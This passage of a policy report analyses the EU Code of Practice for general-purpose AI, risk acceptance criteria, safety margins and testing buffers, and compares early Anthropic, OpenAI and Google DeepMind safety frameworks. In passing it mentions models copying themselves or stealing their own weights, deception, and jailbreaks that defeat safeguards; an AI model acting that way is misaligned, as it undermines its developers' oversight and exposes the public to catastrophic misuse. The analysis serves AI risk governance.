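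Raman and colleagues, whose recommendations came out the same month, expected less from risk estimates. They thought estimates for rare and novel catastrophes might span a very broad range of plausible figures, so they called for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For CBRN weapons, they would set the threshold where a model becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. They acknowledge that this could be too strict in some cases, because a novice who can't get hold of the materials may have almost no chance of success however good the advice. They accept being too strict in such cases while reliable estimates are lacking.

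They give fairly specific advice on safety margins. If a study measures how much a model helps people and its confidence interval overlaps the threshold, the developer should repeat the study with more participants. For models whose weights anyone can download, the threshold might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. But developers shouldn't treat every detectable improvement as intolerable, since that would discourage them from testing carefully.

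Raman and colleagues also argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can often get around them. Here they disagree substantially with Campos and colleagues. If safeguards don't count, a threshold is a cap on what the model can do, and residual risk doesn't affect the decision.

All three groups wanted regulators to have a leading role in setting the limit. Raman and colleagues cite *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing systemic risk. Between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt a model immediately when it crossed one.

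### The drafts of the Code

The AI Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead four working groups, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

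The first draft appeared in November 2024, and a survey on it drew 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December. It supported stricter rules at higher risk tiers and suggested "if-then" requirements: if a model had capability X, the developer would put safeguards Y in place and track them with performance indicators Z. These resembled the paired indicators that Campos and colleagues proposed two months later.

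The second draft, as quoted by Raman and colleagues, required a developer to state the conditions under which work on a model "will not proceed due to insufficient mitigations". Mitigations could be insufficient because they failed to keep the risk below an unacceptable level, or because they failed to reduce it appropriately even though it was already below that level. The second condition resembles the British rule that an operator must keep reducing a tolerable risk for as long as this is reasonably practicable.

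The third draft of the Code came out on 11 March 2025. According to techUK (2025), a British trade association, developers would identify systemic risks, analyse their severity and likelihood, and then judge whether each was acceptable or needed mitigation. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, developers had to define the criteria by which safeguards would make a risk acceptable and separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers.

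Those two labels are hard to apply when the tiers describe capabilities, because whether a capability is acceptable can depend on who has access to the model. For example, the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen might be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download but acceptable in one that only vetted biologists can use.

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. It no longer divides tiers into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Instead, developers define the tiers and explain how they use them to decide what is acceptable. It has ten commitments, down from the sixteen reported in March in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, and no longer includes the second draft's performance indicators.

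### What the final text requires

The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory adopts a framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models are acceptable. Four risks always count as systemic: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The signatory must also look for others.

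**Measure 1.1, point 2,** lists what the framework must contain on acceptance:

- a description and justification of the acceptance criteria, including the risk tiers;
- a high-level description of the safeguards the developer would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached;
- an account of whether outsiders, such as governments, influence the decision to proceed, and if so, how.

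Developers can give the timeline estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on joint forecasts with competitors, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate is useful because some safeguards take a long time to build. A developer that expects to reach the next tier in six months should already be working on them.

The item on safeguards requires less than Campos and colleagues' proposal. The tiers must be measurable, but the framework need only describe the matching safeguards at a high level. A developer can write "robust filters" without stating in advance how often the filters may fail, though it must later show that its safeguards are good enough, including against deliberate attacks.

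Measure 3.4 of the Code requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. This goes beyond capability testing, since a developer can no longer stop at the finding that a model could help someone build a weapon. But the estimate may be qualitative. The examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a cell in a grid such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

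**Measure 4.1** contains the acceptance criteria. For each of the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities. It may also use other metrics, such as risk estimates or the model's "propensities" (its behavioral tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive). At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a developer could release a model that had passed every tier, and its framework would not specify what to do about a more dangerous one. For other risks, developers may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

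The developer must then describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify why this approach ensures that the risk is acceptable. It must do the same for the overall risk, because several risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for combining them.

A developer also has to include a safety margin when it applies its criteria. The margin must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

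- **The risk itself may change.** For example, a model may become more capable after the assessment, when users connect it to better tools.
- **The assessment may be wrong.** Testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards may fail.** People may get around them or switch them off.

The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The Code sets no minimum size.

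Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, the developer must act before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it must add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail, in a Model Report, why the model's risks are acceptable, and to explain the safety margins. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describe how the developer reached its decision and whether outsiders contributed. It normally goes to the EU's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. Under the next measure, the developer compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks at full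 capability, so the AI Office can see something close to both residual and inherent risk.

The Seoul pledge has no equivalent of the Code's safety margin, tier not yet reached or timeline estimate. The Code also lets an outside body see a company's reasoning, because the company must give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. The public may see much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

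### The missing number

The Code contains no numerical limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum probability of catastrophe, and each developer sets its own level. Other provisions do use numbers. For example, the Code requires an initial report within ten days if a model's involvement has led to someone's death, and it defines a typical outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

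There are good reasons for this. As discussed earlier, the estimates are uncertain and there is a temptation to produce low ones. The four specified risks also have no common unit. Deaths are a natural measure of the harm from biological weapons but a poor one for election manipulation.

Experts had not settled on an answer for the drafters to adopt, either. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published a month after the Code, participants disagreed on how to set thresholds and on what companies should do when a model crosses one. But they widely agreed that the computing power used in training should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

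Another question is who has the authority to decide how many deaths Europeans should be prepared to risk. The experts who led the drafting describe themselves, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, as independent and appointed by the Commission. It would be odd for such a group to make that decision in a voluntary document.

It's odd for an AI company to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the company profits from releasing a model while other people bear most of the risk. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Raman and colleagues add that tolerance for risk varies between countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one, and the poorer country has even less influence over the company's choice.

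Leaving the level open also makes frameworks hard to compare. One developer could accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack and another 1 in 10,000, and both could have a complete set of tiers, margins and justifications. If the first releases products faster, the second will be under pressure to relax its limit.

The justification that Measure 4.1 requires is also partly circular. A developer must show that its criteria ensure the risks are acceptable, but the Code defines "acceptable" only through those same criteria. To avoid this circularity, the developer has to use an outside standard, such as a limit from another industry. The Code doesn't specify which standard to use, although the AI Office can question the developer's choice.

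The drafters were probably right not to put a single figure in the Code in 2025. But the arguments against a common limit are much weaker against requiring each developer to state its own. Campos and colleagues had already proposed stating a limit as a described scenario with a probability attached, which would suit even risks with no obvious unit. If the Code had required such statements, the AI Office could at least have seen which developers accepted the most risk.

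### METR's sample framework

A month after the Code came out, METR published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers. It takes the perspective of an imaginary company and follows the Code closely, though METR warns that the template may not fully comply and that its safeguards may not be sufficient.

METR's tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models whose expert-level guidance significantly increases a non-expert's chance of success with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. To make this measurable, METR refers to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent level. METR presumes that any model that scores similarly on biological tests has reached the tier too, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows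 otherwise.

For a model at this tier, the imaginary company must protect the weights against most malicious attackers before it develops the model. Before it releases the model, it must verify the identity of users who want advanced help with chemistry or biology, monitor for misuse, and filter dangerous requests and answers. It must also show that red-teamers can't find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, in thousands of hours of testing. It would not publish the weights.

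A company whose models have already reached this tier needs a higher one. METR suggests setting it at the point where a model raises experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The template's timeline estimate has blanks for the dates by which the company sees a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that its models will exceed their current tier.

METR occasionally calls its tiers "unacceptable", probably a leftover from an earlier version based on the third draft of the Code. More importantly, the template lists what the company will consider in its final decision, including test results, the potential scale and probability of harm, and safety margins, but gives no rule for what combination of these would make a risk acceptable. METR notes that the Code prescribes no method for overall risk, and METR gives Campos and colleagues' 10 per cent limit as one example.

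### A complete criterion for biological risk

The following invented criterion adds the missing rule. A company has trained a model that can guide people with basic biology training through making a dangerous pathogen. It first sets a limit on harm, requiring the chance that its models together cause an attack that kills more than 100 people to stay below 1 in 5,000 a year. It counts only attacks that would not have happened with the resources available in 2023. Because all its models share the limit and the baseline stays fixed, the company doesn't get a new risk allowance with each release.

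It gives half of this allowance, 1 in 10,000 a year, to biological attacks. The rest of its entries are as follows.

| What the Code asks for | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers based on capabilities (Measure 4.1) | **Tier 1:** in a trial with harmless organisms, people with basic training who use the model without safeguards complete the work at least twice as often as people with only the internet of 2023. Until the trial is finished, test scores as high as those of earlier models at this tier count as reaching it. **Tier 2:** with the model's help, expert biologists match a leading state laboratory on at least half of a set of harmless design problems. |
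| A tier not yet reached (Measure 4.1) | The new model has reached tier 1 but not tier 2. |
| Safeguards at each tier (Measure 1.1) | **Tier 1:** protection of the weights against most malicious attackers, filters, monitoring and, if needed, identity checks. **Tier 2:** protection against theft by states, and access only for vetted institutions. |
| How the tiers decide acceptability (Measure 4.1) | At either tier, the company proceeds only if the safeguards are in place and the estimated risk, multiplied by the safety margin, is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Below tier 1, ordinary safeguards are enough, because the company's risk model puts such models under the limit. |
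| Overall risk (Measure 4.1) | Other CBRN attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control each get a limit of 1 in 30,000 a year for events that kill more than 100 people. Manipulation has its own tiers and a separate limit. The overall risk is acceptable only if the company meets every limit. |
| Timeline estimate (Measure 1.1) | A 10 per cent chance of a tier 2 model within 6 months, 50 per cent within 14 and 90 per cent within 36, based on test scores of the last four models and a survey of biologists. The main assumption is that scores keep rising at the same rate. The main uncertainty is whether practical laboratory skills keep up with them. |
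| Outside input (Measure 1.1) | The national biosecurity agency sees the draft decision and has ten working days to comment. If it objects, the company's board must decide. |

The limits for deadly events add up as intended:

1/10,000 + 3 × 1/30,000 = 1/5,000.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so this works even if the risks are connected.

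For the risk estimate under Measure 3.4, the company uses the same made-up figures as the earlier filter case: 200 would-be attackers a year, each with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of success if they get unrestricted help. In its first tests, the safeguards let about one such person in 1,000 get useful help, whether by tricking the filters or by using a stolen copy. The estimated risk is

200 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.00002 a year,

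or 1 in 50,000.

The company now applies its safety margin. It multiplies the estimated risk by 2 because better tools could make the model more helpful before the next assessment. It multiplies by another 2 because later tests of its previous models revealed up to twice the ability that the first tests had found. It also multiplies by 5 because a new jailbreak might spread before its engineers can block it. Together, these raise the estimate 20-fold, to 1 in 2,500 a year, which is four times the limit.

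The model would have passed easily without the margin, but with it, the company must hold the model back under Measure 4.2. The company restricts advanced biology help to users whose identity and employer it has checked, then repeats the assessment. About one would-be attacker in 5,000 now gets useful help, so the estimate drops to 1 in 250,000 a year, or 1 in 12,500 with the margin, which is below the limit. The other risks are also below their limits, so the company can release the model.

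The Model Report sets out this calculation and the conditions under which it would fail, as Measure 7.2 requires. With the other figures unchanged, the risk would reach the limit if the number of would-be attackers rose from 200 to 250, or if the safeguards let through one in 4,000. A jailbreak that keeps working for weeks could also bring the risk to the limit. The report also records what the biosecurity agency said about the decision.

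The company still has to justify the figure of 1 in 5,000. It could cite HSE's identical limit for industrial disasters, but that limit marks where the risk from a single site becomes intolerable, and an operator just below it must still make every reasonably practicable improvement. An accident at a chemical plant also can't cause a pandemic, while the company's criterion treats an attack that kills 101 people the same as one that kills millions. A more careful company would add a much lower limit for the largest disasters.

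The failure rate of the safeguards is hard to prove as well. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in 4,000 succeeds, testers would need about 12,000 independent attempts with no successes, and those attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers. The figure of 200 attackers is even harder to check. If the true number were 2,000, the release would exceed the limit by a factor of eight.

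The company could have avoided these difficulties by writing its criterion in words. It could have kept the same tiers, rated the risk as "unlikely" with "critical" impact, raised the rating one step as a safety margin, and accepted any result no worse than "moderate". That version would also have an entry for every clause of the Code. But both sets of safeguards could plausibly receive the same rating, in which case the criterion would not have stopped the first release.

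## Whether the 2023 and 2024 thresholds count as acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, an acceptance criterion has three parts: measurable tiers, a method for using them to decide what is acceptable, and a justification for that method. Anyone can check the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before 2025 for each part.

The companies wrote the versions below roughly nine to nineteen months before the Code came out, so a missing part broke no rule. Anthropic has less excuse than the others because it published version 2.0 five months after the Seoul pledge, where it promised to define intolerable risks and keep residual risk below its thresholds, and it wrote that the new version helped to meet that pledge.

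### The three frameworks against Measure 4.1

| What Measure 4.1 asks for | Anthropic, version 2.0 | OpenAI, beta | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on capabilities | **Yes.** The thresholds describe what a model can do. | **Yes.** Every level describes what a model can do. | **Yes.** Each level is the minimum ability a model needs to cause a certain severe harm. |
| Measurable tiers | **Partly.** "Dramatic acceleration" of AI progress has a figure, but "significantly help" with weapons has none. | **Partly.** A few levels have figures, such as making attackers twice as fast. Most rely on words such as "meaningfully". | **Partly.** One AI research level has an example figure, a tripled pace of progress. The pass marks for tests were still to come. |
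| At least one tier not yet reached | **Yes.** Anthropic judged all its models to be below the thresholds. | **Yes.** Every category has a critical level far above the models of the time. | **Yes.** The company expected to have the framework running well before these risks arose. |
| The Code's four specified risks | **Partly.** CBRN weapons have a threshold. Loss of control comes in only through AI research, cyberattacks were under assessment, and persuasion is missing. | **Yes.** The four categories roughly match the Code's four risks. | **Partly.** Biology and cyberattacks have levels. Other CBRN weapons and misaligned AI were future work, and manipulation is missing. |
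| A rule for deciding what is acceptable | **Partly.** A model must be far enough below the thresholds or have the Required Safeguards, but red-teaming had no pass mark and the safeguards for AI research were unfinished. | **Yes.** After mitigation, OpenAI may release a model at medium or below and develop it further at high or below. | **No.** The company promised "appropriate" mitigations but had not matched them to its levels. |
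| A justification of the rule | **Partly.** Anthropic gives reasons for its thresholds but no argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. | **Partly.** OpenAI gives a reason for each level but seldom explains why medium is low enough for release. | **No.** Each level has a rationale, but there was no rule to justify. |
| Overall risk | **No.** Anthropic judged each threshold separately. | **No.** A model passes if each category passes, however many are at medium. | **No.** The company judged each level separately. |

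Anthropic could accept a model on the grounds that it had not reached the next tier. Those grounds would no longer have applied once a model crossed the weapons threshold, because the company had not defined a higher one. It had promised to do so before deploying such a model. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, lists a higher tier for both weapons and AI research.

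OpenAI's risk categories matched the Code's surprisingly well. Its autonomy category included a model that copies itself or steals its own weights, and it counted tests for deception under persuasion. OpenAI described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

Google DeepMind also had an autonomy level, but it defined the danger as misuse, in which somebody directs a capable agent to do harm. The framework did not cover a model acting against people on its own, which Google DeepMind listed as future work. Anthropic considered persuasion but left it out because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

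All three companies fail on overall risk. OpenAI at least saw the problem, since it wrote that its categories were likely to interact, but its rule would still have let it release a model that scored medium on both persuasion and cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definitions, such a model writes as persuasively as a typical person, at almost no cost, and makes attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. A criminal gang could use it to trick employees into giving up their passwords, and then to hack through the rest of the network faster.

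The blog post *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* contrasts OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which scored individual capabilities, with Anthropic, whose safety levels took a broader view. That is accurate for version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, which gave each model a single level. But one dangerous capability was enough to raise that level, while several moderately worrying ones were not, so Anthropic wasn't adding risks up either.

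### The case for calling them criteria

A capability threshold can be part of an acceptance criterion under the Code, even though a capability isn't a risk, as critics often point out. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define their tiers in terms of capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. If capability thresholds didn't count, no framework that follows the Code would have an acceptance criterion for the four specified risks.

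A threshold with required safeguards is also a conditional rule for proceeding, as Koessler and colleagues argued. In principle, every model either satisfies the rule in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or doesn't. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels specify "what has to be true substantively of our models and our security" for safe training and deployment, which is very close to the definition of an acceptance criterion.

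In *Responsible Scaling*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with British government guidance. They praised Anthropic for recognising that, besides carrying out procedures such as tests, a company needs a risk target and has to keep reducing the risk until it meets that target.

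OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework is an even better example of an acceptance criterion, because OpenAI used the post-mitigation score to try to base the release decision on residual risk. Of the three companies, only OpenAI stated in one sentence which scores allowed a release.

Later usage also favours this reading. In their 2026 survey of open problems in risk management, Ziosi and colleagues treat capability thresholds as the most common form of acceptance criteria in frontier AI. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, includes a section called "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria". That title is weak evidence about the 2024 text, though, because the Code was out by then and the company had a good reason to use its vocabulary.

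### When to add safeguards and when to stop

The main argument against equating thresholds with acceptance criteria is that a threshold defines when a company should do more, but not when it has done enough. Similarly, a town can use a mark on a river gauge to decide when to start stacking sandbags, but not how high to stack them.

This criticism is right about a bare threshold, and it fairly describes Google DeepMind's first framework. It is much less fair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which both specified when their safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic could stop strengthening its defences against misuse once realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently and the company could fix any breach before it meaningfully increased an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic deliberately moved in this direction between the two versions of its framework.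 Its list of changes describes the new safeguard requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes.

OpenAI considered its mitigations sufficient if a model that scored high before them scored medium when tested again. Retesting works well for safeguards that change what the model will do, such as training it to refuse, but badly for restrictions on who may use the model, which OpenAI also counted as a possible mitigation. If the company offers a model only to vetted biologists, the same tests should give the same score because the model is as capable as before. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide that the restriction lowered the risk by one level, and the framework has no rule for making that decision.

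A company can also have a decision rule without a capability threshold, as NAVER did with its grid. So a threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for an acceptance criterion. A company has a criterion if it has written down what must be true before it goes ahead.

### Wording that resists measurement

Another objection is that people can't check a decision against a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Suppose 100 people with basic biology training try a harmless laboratory task using the internet, and 4 succeed. Another 100 use both the internet and the model, and 8 succeed. The success rate has doubled, but 92 of the 100 people with the model still couldn't do the task. Two honest experts could disagree about whether this help is "meaningful", and a company that wants to release the model will be tempted to side with the expert who thinks it isn't.

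In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought that experts could easily disagree about what that meant, and that nobody could therefore verify whether a model had crossed the line. The thezvi blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's document but called it "very vague" in several places.

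OpenAI partly defined a measurable threshold. Its sample scorecard describes an experiment in which trained biologists write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT. The scorecard has "X%" in place of the results. It also has "X%" as the largest allowed improvement in a test of whether people can find DNA suppliers that don't screen orders. The scorecard is only a template, but OpenAI did not give these cut-offs anywhere else in the framework.

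Anthropic showed in version 1.0 that a company could write a precise threshold. Anyone with access to the model and the five autonomy tasks could check whether the model had passed. But Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out that such a result is difficult to translate into a level of risk to society. The threshold was also in the wrong place, as Anthropic concluded a year later.

In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, staff had to argue from all the available evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold. This probably made Anthropic's judgements more accurate, but it also made them harder for outsiders to check, because the company now chose both the tests and the standard for passing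 them after building the model.

A vaguely worded criterion is weaker, but it is still a criterion. British companies have worked for decades under the equally vague phrase "grossly disproportionate", and they can consult a record of HSE's decisions applying it to individual cases. AI developers had no such record in 2024, and each company interpreted its own wording.

### No probability of harm

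None of the three AI frameworks limits the probability of harm with a figure, as HSE does.

Ziosi and colleagues see this as the main difference between acceptance criteria in AI and in other fields. Even when a company links its threshold to a scenario of harm, the link mainly shows that the harm is possible.

Marta Ziosi and her co-authors list how to tie acceptance criteria to harms as an open problem. They sort open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of methods that people already agree on. They classify this one as a conflict with established risk management. If they are right, the problem would remain even if a company applied its capability thresholds flawlessly. Ziosi, the lead author, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, so she is not hostile to the Code.

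Anderson-Samways and colleagues had proposed numerical thresholds two years earlier. They drew on a survey of safety rules in several countries and industries, where the highest tolerated frequency of accidents killing 1,000 or more people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. They tentatively suggested that Anthropic set its ASL-4 threshold within that range and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower.

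Anderson-Samways and colleagues also estimated how far Anthropic was from this. One of the company's early guesses was that a model would reach ASL-4 when AI became the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. They took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. They cited research that put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster on this scale, without AI, above 1 in 100, which is at least 100 times the most permissive limit in the survey. The threshold would also rise with the non-AI risk, so if advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 1 in 10, the risk from AI would have to reach 1 in 10 before the company reacted.

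This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted a 1-in-100 chance of disaster. The company offered the ASL-4 definition as a guess, and the definition concerned a model's risk before safeguards. The limits that Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed also explicitly applied to risk before mitigation. Their numbers would have made a better trigger, but Anthropic would still have needed a separate limit on the risk that remained after mitigation.

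The Code accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate", so the lack of a number doesn't by itself prevent the early frameworks' thresholds from counting as acceptance criteria.

OpenAI's "medium" measures something different from the Code's similar-looking "moderate". OpenAI defined medium by what a model can do, while the Code's score has to reflect how likely and how bad the harm is. Some of OpenAI's reasons do concern likelihood. It thought that help for experts posed limited risk because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation", presumably a reputation they would not want to lose. Anthropic argued that help for people with basic training could greatly increase the number of potential attackers, and that there was no clear reason to expect better defences to make up for it. With some work, either company could have turned these rough qualitative arguments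 about probability into the kind of estimate that the Code accepts.

Ziosi and colleagues also point out that capability tests are a poor guide to harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights. The Code lets developers use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks, which include manipulation. The harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on how many people talk to it and who controls it, and no test of persuasiveness can measure either. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale had this weakness, and the Code's capability tiers can have it too.

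### Whether the safeguards are good enough

The hardest objection to answer is that none of the companies showed that its safeguards would bring the risk down to a stated level. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers show this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could build one around its framework by arguing that a model is below every threshold or has all the promised safeguards. But this would show only that the developer had followed its own policy, so the safety case would also have to explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

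Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases developed as an alternative, in which the company has to argue that its system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective that an AI model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million a year. The limits in the survey that Anderson-Samways and colleagues used range from a thousand times more permissive than this to a thousand times stricter.

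The choice of limit makes an enormous difference to the safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical case, an unfiltered model would lead to 0.02 extra attacks a year. Suppose that each of these attacks would kill at least 1,000 people. The share of would-be attackers who may get past the filter is the limit divided by 0.02:

| Highest acceptable frequency | Share of attackers who may get past the filter |
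|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year (most permissive in the survey) | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10 million a year (Buhl and colleagues' illustration) | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion a year (strictest in the survey) | 1 in 200 million |

Every row has the same model and capability threshold. A company that has only decided to add "strong safeguards" at this threshold could mean any of the rows, and no amount of testing could demonstrate the last one.

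Anthropic's only stated justification for its Required Safeguards was that it had weighed risks and benefits and believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment. Ziosi and colleagues consider such cost-benefit reasoning poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and high uncertainty, because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. HSE also considers cost when deciding how much safety to demand, but only for risks below a ceiling. Anthropic stated no ceiling, so a reader can't tell what it would have done if the achievable safeguards had left too much risk.

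In partial defense of Anthropic, its 2023 baseline for weapons and its red-teaming standard together suggest an acceptable level of risk not much higher than the world faced in 2023. That is a reasonable aim, and it doesn't need a probability. But readers have to infer it, and Anthropic admitted that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. The company also kept the option of lowering its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, in which case the total risk could rise well above the 2023 level.

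### No criterion, an implicit one or an unjustified one

The claim that the early frameworks lacked acceptance criteria can mean three things. A framework might have no criterion for which models may go ahead. It might have an implicit criterion, a rule from which readers have to infer how much risk the company accepts. Or it might have an explicit criterion that the company hasn't justified. Each of the three developers fits a different description.

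**OpenAI had an explicit criterion but did not adequately justify it.** An outsider who knew a model's post-mitigation scores could have predicted whether OpenAI's rule allowed a release, but could not have found out why the limit was set at medium. OpenAI's comment about experts and their reputations gives some reason to tolerate a medium score for CBRN weapons, although it doesn't rule out a rogue expert. For persuasion, OpenAI compared a medium-scoring model to "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" that could affect politics and help scammers, but did not explain why that harm was acceptable. thezvi thought the critical thresholds were too high, and OpenAI's brief rationales left little basis for settling the disagreement.

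OpenAI directly explained how it used its tiers to decide what was acceptable, as Measure 4.1 requires, so its criterion was explicit in that sense. One could still argue that it was implicit, because OpenAI's scores described abilities and it never stated a risk tolerance. By that standard, all three developers had at best an implicit criterion.

Anthropic had an implicit criterion. Both versions of its framework contain a rule for proceeding. An outsider could have predicted the decision in clear cases, such as a filter that fails half the time. In closer cases, the decision depended on what Anthropic meant by "acceptable", which it had not written down. Publishing its "accepted risk range" would have made the criterion explicit.

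Google DeepMind did not yet have an acceptance criterion. It had described dangerous abilities with some care and given a reason for each, but it hadn't decided which mitigations went with which ability, so even an outsider who knew everything about a model and its safeguards couldn't have worked out whether the company would release it.

Google DeepMind's framework included an incident target at deployment level 2, which limited what may go wrong after mitigation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a limit. If Google DeepMind had assigned this level to its biology thresholds and published the number, it would have had the clearest acceptance criterion of any developer in 2024.

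## Safety buffers and forecasts before the Code, and how they fared

Besides acceptance criteria, the Code requires a safety margin and an estimate of when a developer's models will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached. The early frameworks addressed a narrower problem, that a model could become dangerous between tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to use tests that would trigger before a model became dangerous, while OpenAI relied on frequent testing and internal forecasts.

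### Measuring the distance to a threshold

Anthropic and the other two companies mostly measured a model's progress in effective compute, which counts improvements in method as if they were extra computing power. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a method that gets three times as much out of each operation, its new model has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute of the old one.

A company has to infer this figure from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen. In 2024, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data on subjects such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large.

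Models also improve after their main training, through fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes), better prompts and better tools. Anthropic had no good metric for these improvements, so it used the number of months elapsed instead. Google DeepMind did the same for fine-tuning.

| Framework | When the company tests again | Buffer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | After every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold |
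| OpenAI, beta | After an increase of more than 2-fold or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and whenever else it is needed to catch a non-trivial change | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | After every 6-fold increase and every 3 months of fine-tuning (an aim) | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | After a 4-fold increase, or 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | No fixed size |

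To see how a buffer works, suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With Anthropic's sixfold buffer, the test should come back positive at 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests the model just before it reaches 100 units and gets a negative result. The next test is due after a fourfold increase, at about 400 units. It comes back positive, and the model can still grow by a factor of

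600 ÷ 400 = 1.5

before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval for this reason, so that training could continue safely while the tests were under way. If a training run adds units at a steady rate and would reach 600 on day 90, it reaches 400 on day 60. That leaves 30 days for the tests and the decision, which is about as long as Anthropic later said they should take.

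Google DeepMind's safety buffer was the same size as the interval between its tests. If a test at 100 units narrowly missed the warning sign, the next would be due at 600, when the model would already be dangerous. The company could test sooner, but its planned schedule left no time to run the tests and respond.

OpenAI had the shortest interval but did not say how early its tests would give a warning. If a test could detect a high-risk model only at 600 units, a model just below that level could reach almost 1,200 units before the next required test. OpenAI's four-level scale gave some protection, since a model would normally score medium before it scored high. Its technical team also had to report to the company's leadership and board every month.

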